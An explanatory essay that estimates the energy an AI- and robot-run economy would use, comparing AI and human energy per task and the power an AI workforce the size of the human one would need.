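# Energy demand of an economy transformed by advanced AI and robotics

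## What would use energy in an economy run by AI and robots, and how much is used now?

An economy transformed by AI and robotics would need energy to run the computers that do its mental work, to power the machines that do its physical work, and to build more of both. Energy may determine how large such an economy could get, and how quickly. Today the supply of labor grows only about as fast as the human population. If machines could do the work, the supply of labor would depend on how many machines the economy could build and keep running.

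Most estimates start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The term has several senses, but cost matters for energy demand because an AI that needed the output of a power station to do one accountant's job would not replace accountants or change world energy use much. The estimates usually assume capable robots as well, since an AI confined to a data centre cannot dig ore or lay cable.

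### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. Its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts. National statistics usually give electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh) and total energy in exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, or about 278 TWh.

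Statisticians report energy per year, but the size of an economy is easier to think about in watts. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 0.055 TW, or 55 GW. Dividing exajoules by the 31.5 million seconds in a year also gives average power, so one terawatt running all year comes to 31.5 EJ.

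Capacity is the most power that a device can deliver or draw, and it can be much higher than the device's average power. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that the world added about 600 GW of solar capacity in 2025, while solar generation rose by 600 TWh, an average of only 68 GW. Some of those panels were installed late in the year, but most of the difference comes from night, cloud and winter. For computing, the research group Epoch AI estimates on its page *AI energy use* that AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from the 55 GW average would not give the average power used by everything else, because 30 GW is the most those data centres could draw at the end of the year, rather than their average draw over the year.

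### Primary energy and electricity

Primary energy is energy as found in fuel, sunlight or wind, before losses in turning it into electricity or useful heat. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a world total of 600 EJ for 2025, or an average of 19 TW, counting commercially traded fuels and modern renewables. The IEA's total is higher, at 655 EJ or 21 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the gap is probably firewood and other fuel that people gather rather than buy. The difference does not affect the long-range argument, so 19 TW is an adequate baseline.

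Far less than 19 TW ends up as useful energy. Fossil fuels make up 86% of the Energy Institute's total, and roughly two-thirds of their energy is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. A data centre that draws 1 GW from fossil-fuelled plants that waste two-thirds of their fuel's energy uses about 3 GW of primary energy.

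A country's primary energy use also depends on how the energy is counted. The Energy Institute counts nuclear power by the heat that goes into the turbines, but hydro, wind and solar power by the electricity that comes out. In 2025 the world's nuclear plants generated 2,845 TWh and its dams 4,479 TWh, yet nuclear power enters the primary total at 31 EJ and hydro at only 16 EJ. A switch from coal to solar could therefore look like a large fall in energy use. For the same reason, a petawatt of solar electricity would do about three times the work of a petawatt of coal burnt in power stations.

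The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* puts global electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, an average of 3.3 TW. The Energy Institute's figure of 32,202 TWh, or 3.7 TW, is for gross generation, which includes the electricity that power stations use themselves and the electricity lost in the grid.

### A ladder of magnitudes

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a resting body, brain included, on about 100. World primary energy use averages 2,300 watts per person, about 23 times what a resting body uses. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the average is 8,600 watts per person in the United States, 3,600 in China, 850 in India and 450 in Africa.

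Sunlight is the largest energy flow in this comparison. It carries about 1,361 watts per square metre outside the atmosphere, and the Earth intercepts it over an area of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the size of the planet's disc as seen from the Sun. The total is 174 PW, roughly 9,000 times present energy use. The planet reflects about 30% of this back to space.

| | Average power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
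| Human brain | 20 W | |
| Resting human body | 100 W | |
| Primary energy per person | 2,300 W | Energy Institute, 2025 |
| World data centres | 55 GW | IEA, 2025 |
| World electricity consumption | 3.3 TW | IEA, 2025 |
| World primary energy | 19 TW | Energy Institute, 2025 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | Top of the atmosphere |

The data-centre figure is the least certain of the present-day totals. S&P Global Energy, a market-data firm whose estimates the Energy Institute prints, gives a figure about 60% higher, at 788 TWh for 2025, or 90 GW. Its analysts start from a database of individual sites and assume how heavily each one is used. They leave out small server rooms, so wider coverage of small sites can't explain their higher total. The difference is serious for a grid planner, but it matters less for a question about terawatts and petawatts because it is about 0.7 of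 a doubling.

Computing uses little of the world's energy today. Data centres use 55 GW, which is 1.7% of the world's electricity and, counting only the electricity itself, 0.3% of its primary energy. The brains of all 8.2 billion people use about 165 GW, three times as much.

### Computing, moving and making

Future demand splits most usefully by what the energy does.

Computing covers training and running AI systems on any chips, including those inside robots. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists storage, networking gear, cooling and backup power supplies alongside the servers in a data centre. Epoch AI finds that GPUs, the main kind of AI chip, account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, so an estimate based on chip power alone has to be multiplied by about 2.5 to get the total. The IEA projects that all data centres together will use about 950 TWh in 2030, close to double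 the 2025 amount. Full automation would probably bring a larger increase. A hundredfold increase in the power used for computing would take it from 55 GW to 5.5 TW, more than all the electricity the world consumes now.

Moving is the energy that goes into motors, both in robots that walk, lift and carry and in the trucks, ships and aircraft that haul goods between sites. Current statistics give only a rough estimate of it. Oil supplied 201 EJ in 2025, or 6.4 TW, and transport burns most of that, though some oil becomes plastic. Today's figure is also a poor guide to how much energy the same movement would need after electrification. Ember, an energy think tank that works with the Energy Institute on its review, estimates that an electric vehicle needs less than a third as much energy as a comparable vehicle with a combustion engine.

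Making covers mines, smelters, chemical plants, factories and construction. It includes embodied energy, which is the energy used to produce a chip, robot, solar panel or building before it is used. The electricity a chip uses after it is made counts under computing, so that the same energy isn't counted twice.

The energy used to build machines may be minor compared with the energy used to run them when an economy grows slowly, but it becomes significant when growth is fast. Suppose a machine takes as much energy to build as it uses in one year of operation. If the stock of such machines grows by 3% a year, building the additional ones takes 3% as much energy as running the stock. If the stock doubles every year, building them takes 69% as much. The one-year figure is only an illustration, and replacing worn-out machines adds to the energy used in both cases, but the ratio for additional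 machines rises in proportion to the growth rate for any type of machine.

People would also use energy outside this division, to heat and cool their homes, cook, and travel for pleasure. That demand depends on the number of people and how comfortably they live, so there is no obvious reason for it to multiply as the number of machines grows.

### How many doublings away is a petawatt?

Explosive growth means growth in economic output of roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the rate of recent decades, whatever its cause. World output grew by 3.1% in 2025, according to the IEA. "Industrial explosion" is a narrower term. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses it for fast physical growth that arises when robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. It is enough that all the mines,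 plants and machines together can produce another such set without human labour; no single robot has to copy itself.

The natural measure for either process is its doubling time, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. Primary energy supply has grown by 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to the Energy Institute, and at that rate it would double in about 50 years. Growth of 30% a year, compounded annually, equals a continuous rate of 0.262 and a doubling time of 2.6 years. Forethought tentatively suggests that the first doublings of a fully automated robot economy would take about one year each, but its methods need separate examination.

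The number of doublings from 19 TW to a larger figure is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Reaching 1 PW would be a 53-fold increase, or about 5.7 doublings.

| World energy use | Multiple of 19 TW | Doublings | Per person, at today's population | Years at 1.4% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 5.3 | 2.4 | 12 kW | 120 | 6 |
| 1 PW | 53 | 5.7 | 120 kW | 285 | 15 |
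| 10 PW | 530 | 9.0 | 1,200 kW | 450 | 24 |

Starting from the IEA's figure of 21 TW would lower each row by about an eighth of a doubling. The last two columns are for growth in energy use, which need not grow as fast as the economy.

The lowest of the three levels, 100 TW, could come about through ordinary development, without robots. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand rose six-fold over the past 75 years, which is slightly more than the 2.4 doublings needed to reach 100 TW. If everyone alive used energy at the American rate, the total would already be about 70 TW, and people in the United Arab Emirates use almost 15 kW each. A petawatt would be about 120 kW per person, far more than any country uses, and it is hard to see what people would do with that much power unless machines were working for them. Ten petawatts is about 6% of incoming sunlight, and at that scale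 waste heat could itself limit energy use.

The arithmetic shows how long energy use would take to reach a petawatt at a given growth rate, and none of these levels is a forecast. The fast rates assume full automation, with AI that can do the cognitive work and robots that can do the physical work, including building robots. Forethought says people might choose not to automate all physical labour, and calls its analysis a rough research note. The IEA made weaker assumptions. It modelled AI as a task-by-task boost to productivity, with the gains concentrated in the services of rich countries, and found that the extra growth raised world energy demand in 2035 by between 1% and 4%.

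## How does the energy an AI uses on a task compare with a human's?

A present-day AI system uses less energy to write a short reply than a person's brain would use writing the same text. On a long programming job, it can use several times as much energy as the programmer's whole body, but less than the programmer's share of national energy use over the same hour. The comparison depends heavily on how many jobs the computer handles at once and how much of a person's energy use one attributes to the work.

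### Where the energy goes

A language model consists mostly of billions of stored numbers, called parameters. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) fetches parameters from memory and performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

Fetching a model's parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a server with two GPUs and measured the power of the whole server. Working on one maths problem at a time, the model generated about 48 tokens a second. The memory had to deliver all 54 gigabytes of parameters for each token, or about 2.6 terabytes a second. The arithmetic came to 2.6 trillion FLOP a second, less than 1% of the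 two GPUs' capacity. When Luo and colleagues lowered the power limit of each GPU from 600 to 400 watts, the model generated tokens just as fast.

Batching lets operators use each fetch of the model's parameters for many users' requests at once. Energy per token is the server's power divided by the number of tokens it writes per second. On a single maths problem, the server drew about 1,430 watts and used 30 joules per token. With 16 chat requests arriving every second, it drew 1,375 watts and wrote 1,494 tokens a second, which is 0.92 joules per token. Energy per token fell about 32-fold while power hardly changed.

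A GPU can process fewer long answers at once, because the model keeps a working record of each conversation in memory and longer records take up more space. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model could handle 512 ordinary chats at once, but only 128 reasoning problems. GPU energy per token rose from 0.15 joules for the chats to 0.31 joules for the reasoning problems.

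Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) finds that accelerators use 58% of the energy of a typical prompt. Ordinary processors and their memory use 25%, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 10%, and cooling and other building overhead 8%. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) add about 10% for networking between machines, a figure they assumed rather than measured. Google's breakdown implies that total energy is 1.7 times accelerator energy, while Epoch AI's figures imply 2.5 times.

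### From a chat reply to a day of agents

Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 joules. The figure would have been 0.10 Wh if Google had counted little besides the active accelerators. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Microsoft Research modelled large-scale services and estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

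Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 4,625 joules of GPU energy for a reasoning answer, 25 times as much as for the average chat reply. The answers were ten times as long, and each token took more energy. Including the rest of the data centre brings the total to roughly 2 to 3 Wh per answer.

An agent is an AI system that works through a job in many steps, running commands and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Luo and colleagues gave their agent 50 tasks repairing real software. The average task used 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), equal to about 35 minutes at the server's average power. Nothing else ran on the server, which kept drawing power while the agent ran tests and the GPUs were nearly idle. A commercial service would fill those gaps with other customers' work, so the same task would probably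 use well under 830 Wh there.

Companies that run the leading agents don't publish energy figures for them, but users can estimate energy use from the token counts in their own logs. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 Wh for a median session with the coding agent Claude Code and 1,300 Wh for a working day with two or three agents running. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, used a similar method in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026) and got about 600 Wh for a median session and 3,000 Wh for a day.

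| Task | Energy | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, average | 0.05 Wh | GPUs only, measured | Chung and colleagues |
| Chat prompt, median | 0.24 Wh | Data centre, measured | Google |
| Reasoning answer, average | 1.3 Wh | GPUs only, measured | Chung and colleagues |
| Hard maths problem, run alone | 87 Wh | Whole server, measured | Luo and colleagues |
| Agent session, median | 41 Wh | Estimated from token logs | Couch |
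| Agent session, median | 600 Wh | Estimated from token logs | Hausfather |
| Software repair, agent run alone | 830 Wh | Whole server, measured | Luo and colleagues |

The two log-based estimates differ mostly because the work differed. Couch's median session used 592,000 tokens, and Hausfather's used about ten million. Both writers converted tokens to energy using a weak assumption, that re-reading text takes a tenth as much energy as reading it the first time because it costs a tenth as much money. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were text that the agent had already processed and was reading again. Hausfather's eight-week total was 170 kWh, but it could range from 70 to 330 kWh across three conversion methods.

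A median is also a poor guide to total use when a few requests use far more electricity than the rest. In Garland and Heneghan's model of an Australian university, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure per request by the number of prompts people type would understate the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because agents make additional calls that nobody types.

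A day's work is the most useful unit for comparing an AI's energy use with a worker's. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts an eight-hour workday's worth of AI labour at about 10 million tokens. At Hausfather's average of 53 Wh per million tokens, that takes 530 Wh, or 66 watts over the eight hours. The post originally assumed 140 million tokens, which would take 930 watts. The energy an AI uses for a day's work is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Epoch AI also finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

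### Matching the brain's computing rate

Another approach is to estimate how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to match the brain as a whole, and how many watts it would draw. The best-known estimate of the computing power needed is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

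Carlsmith's main calculation, set out in the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from the signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling when the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith argued that learning would probably fit within that range and that the brain's other, mostly slower, forms of signalling would add little.

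The range spans four orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for thinking. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron closely, and applying that to the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If many neurons are noisy or redundant, a model could skip most of them and need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Estimates scaled up from the retina also vary widely. An old estimate that treats the retina as a detector of edges and motion gives 10¹²–10¹⁵ for the whole brain, while newer network models of the retina give 10¹⁶–10²⁰. Carlsmith gave the retina-based estimates less weight because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain.

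Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the data centre's other power use raises that to about 1,750 watts, based on Epoch AI's ratio of total power to GPU power. The newer GB300 performs about 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but on much less precise 4-bit numbers, and draws about 2,500 watts including its share of the data centre.

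| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | H100, 16-bit | GB300, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 18 W | 1.7 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.75 kW | 170 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 175 kW | 17 kW |
| 10²¹ | 1.75 GW | 170 MW |

At Carlsmith's central figure, the hardware draws 8 to 90 times the brain's 20 watts. These are best cases because they assume that the chips do arithmetic at full speed. Luo and colleagues' server, working on one problem, drew as much power as is listed in the H100 row for 10¹⁵ but did only about 0.3% as much arithmetic. Carlsmith set aside limits on memory and on moving data, which are the most important limits when a model writes text for a single user.

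### Does the brain's efficiency cast doubt on AI?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses. The brain needs about 10 watts. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing that gap, a factor of 10¹², would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, first checked the arithmetic behind Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. An average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than nearly anyone had estimated for the brain. A good graphics card already used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation. At that rate, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the estimates Sandberg cited, would take 40 megawatts, 250,000 times less than Krauss's figure.

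Sandberg's main objection was that a machine needn't do a task the way a brain does. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds because it works on a compact representation of the list. Simpler models of neurons could cut energy use by a factor of a hundred, and special-purpose chips could cut it by another factor of ten or a hundred. On this view, the brain proves that a system can think on 20 watts, but a differently designed system could need far less energy or far more.

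I think that is right as a matter of logic, but sorting is a favourable example.

That task is narrow and has a known shortcut. Today's models work less directly on open-ended tasks. Luo and colleagues' agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per software repair and used 830 Wh, compared with the 20 Wh a programmer's brain would use in an hour.

Another reply to Krauss is that the brain's efficiency matters little because electricity is cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine a thousand times less efficient than the brain would draw 20 kilowatts and cost $2 an hour to power, less than most skilled workers earn. A large enough gap would rule AI out, since a machine a billion times less efficient would cost $2 million an hour, but present hardware is far more efficient than that.

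Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied the consequences of cheap machine labour, sees the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect AI to become more efficient. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he supposes that mature technology will at least match biology, which does a brain's worth of thinking on 20 watts. The brain is evidence that this efficiency is physically possible, but not of when chipmakers will reach it.

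### Studies of finished tasks

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions of people and AI doing the same work. Emissions follow energy use only loosely, because some energy sources emit more carbon than others. For a person, they took the average annual emissions of a resident of the United States or India and assigned the work a share based on the time it took. A writer who produces 300 words an hour needs about 50 minutes for a 250-word page, so they estimated 1,400 grams of CO₂ equivalent per page for an American and 180 grams for an Indian. Their estimate for ChatGPT was 2.2 grams per query, including 1.84 grams for the query's share of training emissions. For an illustration, which they assumed takes a person 3.2 hours, the figures were 5,500 grams for an American, 690 for an Indian and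 about 2 for an AI image generator.

They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a human per page and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. Their inputs for ChatGPT and an American writer give a ratio of about 640, not the 1,100 they report, but this hardly affects the conclusion. AI still emits less if the emissions from the writer's life are left out, since a laptop running for those 50 minutes emits 27 grams. The systems they studied are now several years old, and they assumed that one query yields an acceptable page.

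*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found the opposite for programming. On problems from programming contests, working with a language model emitted 20 to 44 times as much carbon as working by hand. The model could not fully solve half of the problems even with human hints, so the total for assisted work includes time for a person to finish them. The manual total covers the energy used for coding, testing and debugging, but not the programmer's home, food or travel.

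That narrower count explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. A 75-watt laptop uses 12.5 Wh in ten minutes. Twenty times that is 250 Wh, or about a thousand Gemini prompts at Google's median, so the study's figure for energy per query was probably much higher than what Google later measured. Contest problems are also a poor basis for judging current systems, which solve far harder problems.

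### What to charge to the human

Whether an AI uses more energy than a person on the same task depends on how much of the person's energy use we count and where the person lives. One of Luo and colleagues' software repairs took an AI 830 Wh of electricity. If a programmer would need an hour for the same repair, their body would use 100 Wh, about an eighth of what the AI used. If we instead count an American programmer's full share of national energy use, the hour comes to 8,600 Wh. That figure is primary energy, and generating the AI's 830 Wh of electricity takes about 2,500 Wh of fossil fuel, so on this basis the AI uses less than a third as much as the person. An Indian programmer's share for the hour is only 850 Wh, so the AI uses about three times as much.

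Failures and checking can also reverse the result. Suppose that half of the AI's attempts fail, and that an American spends 15 minutes checking each one, which uses 2,150 Wh. Each attempt then uses 4,650 Wh in total. A good repair takes two attempts on average, or 9,300 Wh, slightly more than the 8,600 Wh for doing the job by hand. Tomlinson and colleagues noticed the same effect on a smaller scale. They found that the minute a person spends writing a prompt accounts for about 15 times the emissions of the AI's answer.

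However, counting only the energy people use during working hours favors humans in the comparison. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year also uses energy during the other 6,760. Dividing the whole year's energy by the hours worked raises the body's energy use from 100 to about 440 Wh per hour of work, and an American's full energy footprint to 38 kWh.

Both people and AI models use energy before they can do any work. Raising an American to the age of 22 takes about 1,660 megawatt-hours of primary energy at the national average, or 21 kWh for each hour of an 80,000-hour career. Training GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first ChatGPT, took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, and newer models take far more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans, or about what it takes to raise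 180 people. Experiments and abandoned models use several times as much computing as the final run. But a company can run millions of copies of a trained model, while each person has to be raised separately. Ostrovsky estimates that a short chat message uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development. That share would be much larger for a specialised model that few people use.

Replacing a human worker with an AI doesn't save most of the energy the human uses, although all of these comparisons treat that energy as replaceable. A programmer who loses a job to an AI still heats a home, eats and travels. The economy saves perhaps the 75 Wh for the laptop in that hour, plus some lighting and commuting, while the AI adds 830 Wh. Tomlinson and colleagues left such displacement out of their analysis, along with any extra demand that cheaper writing might create. The brain or the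 body is a sensible yardstick for judging whether machines could do a given amount of work on a limited energy supply. An estimate of how much energy the world will use, however, has to add almost all of the AI's consumption to what people already use.

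## How much power would an AI workforce the size of the human one need?

Running enough AI to match the working hours of the world's 3.6 billion workers would take roughly 0.3 TW of electricity at today's efficiency, about a tenth of the world's current electricity consumption. Other reasonable methods give 0.05 to 2.3 TW, and pessimistic assumptions about the brain or chips raise the estimate to tens of terawatts. All these figures assume that AI could do every job, which it can't yet. They include power for computing but not for the robot bodies that physical jobs would need.

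### The formula

Every estimate has the same structure:

average power = workers × computation per hour of work × hours worked per year ÷ (operations per joule × seconds per year) × data-centre overhead

Computation can be measured in FLOPs or tokens, as long as the chips' efficiency is in the same unit. Operations per joule means the efficiency the chips achieve on real work, which is usually well below their rated peak.

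A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a chip can run for nearly all of them. An AI running continuously could therefore cover the hours of 4.4 people.

### Starting from the brain

Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaflop per second (PFLOP/s). Matching someone who works 2,000 hours a year would take 0.23 PFLOP/s, averaged over the whole year. A server with eight GPUs has a peak of about 30 PFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and uses about 12 kW of electricity, including cooling. It could therefore do the work of 130 people at 92 watts each, slightly less than a resting human body uses. Matching 3.6 billion workers would take 0.33 TW, six times what all data centres use now.

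The figure of 92 watts per worker rests on favourable assumptions. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic would need 1.75 kW to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The figure is much lower because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and has 4.4 workers share each brain's worth of computing. It also assumes that eight H100s reach 30 PFLOP/s, which they do only if half the numbers in the model are zeros that the chips can skip. Otherwise their peak is about half that.

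Chips rarely run at their peak rate, because they often have to wait for data from memory, and the server still draws most of its power while they wait. Running at 5% of peak instead of 100% therefore raises the power needed for the same work almost 20-fold.

| FLOP/s to match a brain | Chips at 100% of peak | 30% of peak | 5% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.3 GW | 11 GW | 66 GW |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.33 TW | 1.1 TW | 6.6 TW |
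| 10¹⁷ | 33 TW | 110 TW | 660 TW |

The highest figure, 660 TW, is 35 times the world's present energy use, but nobody would build that workforce with today's chips. Each AI worker would draw 183 kW continuously, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity alone would cost $160,000 a year. Most people earn far less than that, so employers would keep their human workers. If the high brain estimate were correct, full automation would require better hardware or software.

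### Starting from tokens

Another approach is to look at how much text a model processes when it does a person's work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (October 2025) made an estimate of this kind for Epoch AI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.

The estimate starts with the number of tokens GPT-5 produces in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP a day at 5% to 30% of peak. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that allows between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, come to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

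The harder part was deciding how many tokens make up a day's human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. But a model may need more words than a person to reach the same result. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

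The headcount estimate can be converted to power. With data-centre overhead, 480,000 H100s draw about 840 MW, or 120 watts for each of 7 million workers. The estimate assumes these workers work eight hours every day of the year. Allowing for weekends and holidays reduces the average to 82 watts per worker, so 3.6 billion workers would need 0.3 TW. The estimate's confidence interval corresponds to a range from 7 GW to 5 TW.

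### Why the brain-based headcount was so much lower

For comparison, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day by the daily computation of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gave only about 100,000 workers. The article describes this as around 500 times fewer, but 7 million is about 70 times 100,000. Denain and colleagues' abstract mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the factor of 500 probably comes from a draft with a higher estimate.

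A factor of three in the gap comes from working hours, because the brain-based count assumes that each brain runs day and night, while a digital worker needs only eight hours of computing a day. The rest comes from the language model doing less arithmetic than the brain is estimated to do. At the pace of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, a model using 300 billion FLOP per token does 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 400 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The ratio for a real job is smaller, because GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person would.

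The token count leaves out most of the seeing, moving, remembering and learning that a programmer's brain also does. It also covers only tasks that the model can already do, which are likely to be the ones that suit it. The count therefore doesn't show that the brain is wasteful, or that Carlsmith's figure is far too high.

The brain-based calculation above also gave about 0.3 TW, but the agreement is mostly luck, because its generous assumptions about chips happened to cancel its larger amount of arithmetic. It assumed chips running at their peak rate and 2,000 hours of work a year. If the brains instead run nonstop, on chips at the speeds Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's, each worker needs four H100s and about 7 kW, and a workforce the size of the human one needs 26 TW.

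### Starting from token prices

The forum post that puts a workday of AI labour at about 10 million tokens estimates energy use from the price of tokens. Its average inputs are 12 million tokens a workday at $1.40 per million, or about $17. Around 60% of that pays for running the model, and 12% of the running cost is electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a workday uses 20 kWh. For an AI workforce as large as the human one, the author estimates 20,000 TWh a year, or 2.3 TW, about 70% of the world's electricity consumption.

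The original version, which assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, gave a far higher figure. After publication, a reader pointed the author to records of an AI agent doing real analysts' work, such as building financial models and charts. Eight hours of that work cost between $7 and $30, at about $1 per million tokens. The author lowered both inputs, which cut the estimated energy per workday about 40-fold. With the old inputs and everything else unchanged, the total would have been around 95 TW.

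The revised figure is probably still too high, because it relies on two different electricity prices. The author based electricity's share of costs partly on an example of a 1 GW data centre that pays $1.3 billion a year for power, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but then converted that share to energy at 6 cents. This makes the energy look about 2.5 times larger than it is. Using the same price in both steps would give 0.9 TW.

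Prices are an imperfect guide to energy use because they also reflect competition and chip shortages. The post's inputs imply 1.7 kWh per million tokens. Hausfather estimated 0.053 kWh from his own logs, about 30 times less. At that rate, 10 million tokens a day would need an average of only 15 watts per worker, or 0.05 TW in total. Neither figure is based on measured electricity use, so the gap is hard to narrow without data from the companies that run the models.

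### The estimates side by side

Two blog posts use other conversions. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed uses prices and results from software tests to estimate that, on tasks models can already solve, an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. Including overhead, that is 875 Wh per hour of expert work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens a second without pause. An eight-GPU server can run about 15 such agents, at 650 watts each including cooling. An agent that runs only 2,000 hours a year averages 150 watts over the year.

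| Method | Main assumptions | Average per worker | 3.6 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, chips at peak | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 2,000 hours a year | 92 W | 0.33 TW |
| Brain, chips at typical speeds | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s nonstop, 5–30% of peak | 7 kW | 26 TW |
| Tokens, Denain and colleagues | 7 million workers on 480,000 H100s | 82 W | 0.3 TW |
| Tokens, energy from user logs | 10 million a workday, 53 Wh per million | 15 W | 0.05 TW |
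| Tokens, energy from prices | 12 million a workday, $1.40 per million | 630 W | 2.3 TW |
| GPU time, caseymilkweed | Half an H100-hour per hour of work | 200 W | 0.7 TW |
| Running agents, *How Many Digital Employees* | 100 tokens a second, 15 agents per server | 150 W | 0.5 TW |

The power estimate depends most on the amount of computation per hour of work. In the brain-based method, this amount spans four orders of magnitude, a far wider range than that of any input related to chips or buildings. When each input in the forum post's estimate was varied in turn, tokens per workday changed the result most. At 100 million tokens per workday, the post's method would give about 19 TW, as much as the world's total energy use today.

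Token counts are also a poor measure of computation, because agents mostly reread text, which takes much less computation than writing it. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of the tokens coding agents process are reread text, and Hausfather found a similar share in his own logs. In research tests cited by caseymilkweed, agents read 29 million tokens during each eight-hour run and wrote half a million. Ten million tokens in an agent's log may therefore take less computation than writing one million new ones.

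A few jobs that need far more power than the rest can also raise the average sharply. If 99% of work needed 92 watts per worker and the other 1% needed a thousand times as much, the average would be about 1,000 watts and the total 3.6 TW. Current estimates come mostly from programming and office analysis, where computers can check much of the output, so they are weak evidence of how much computing it takes to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract.

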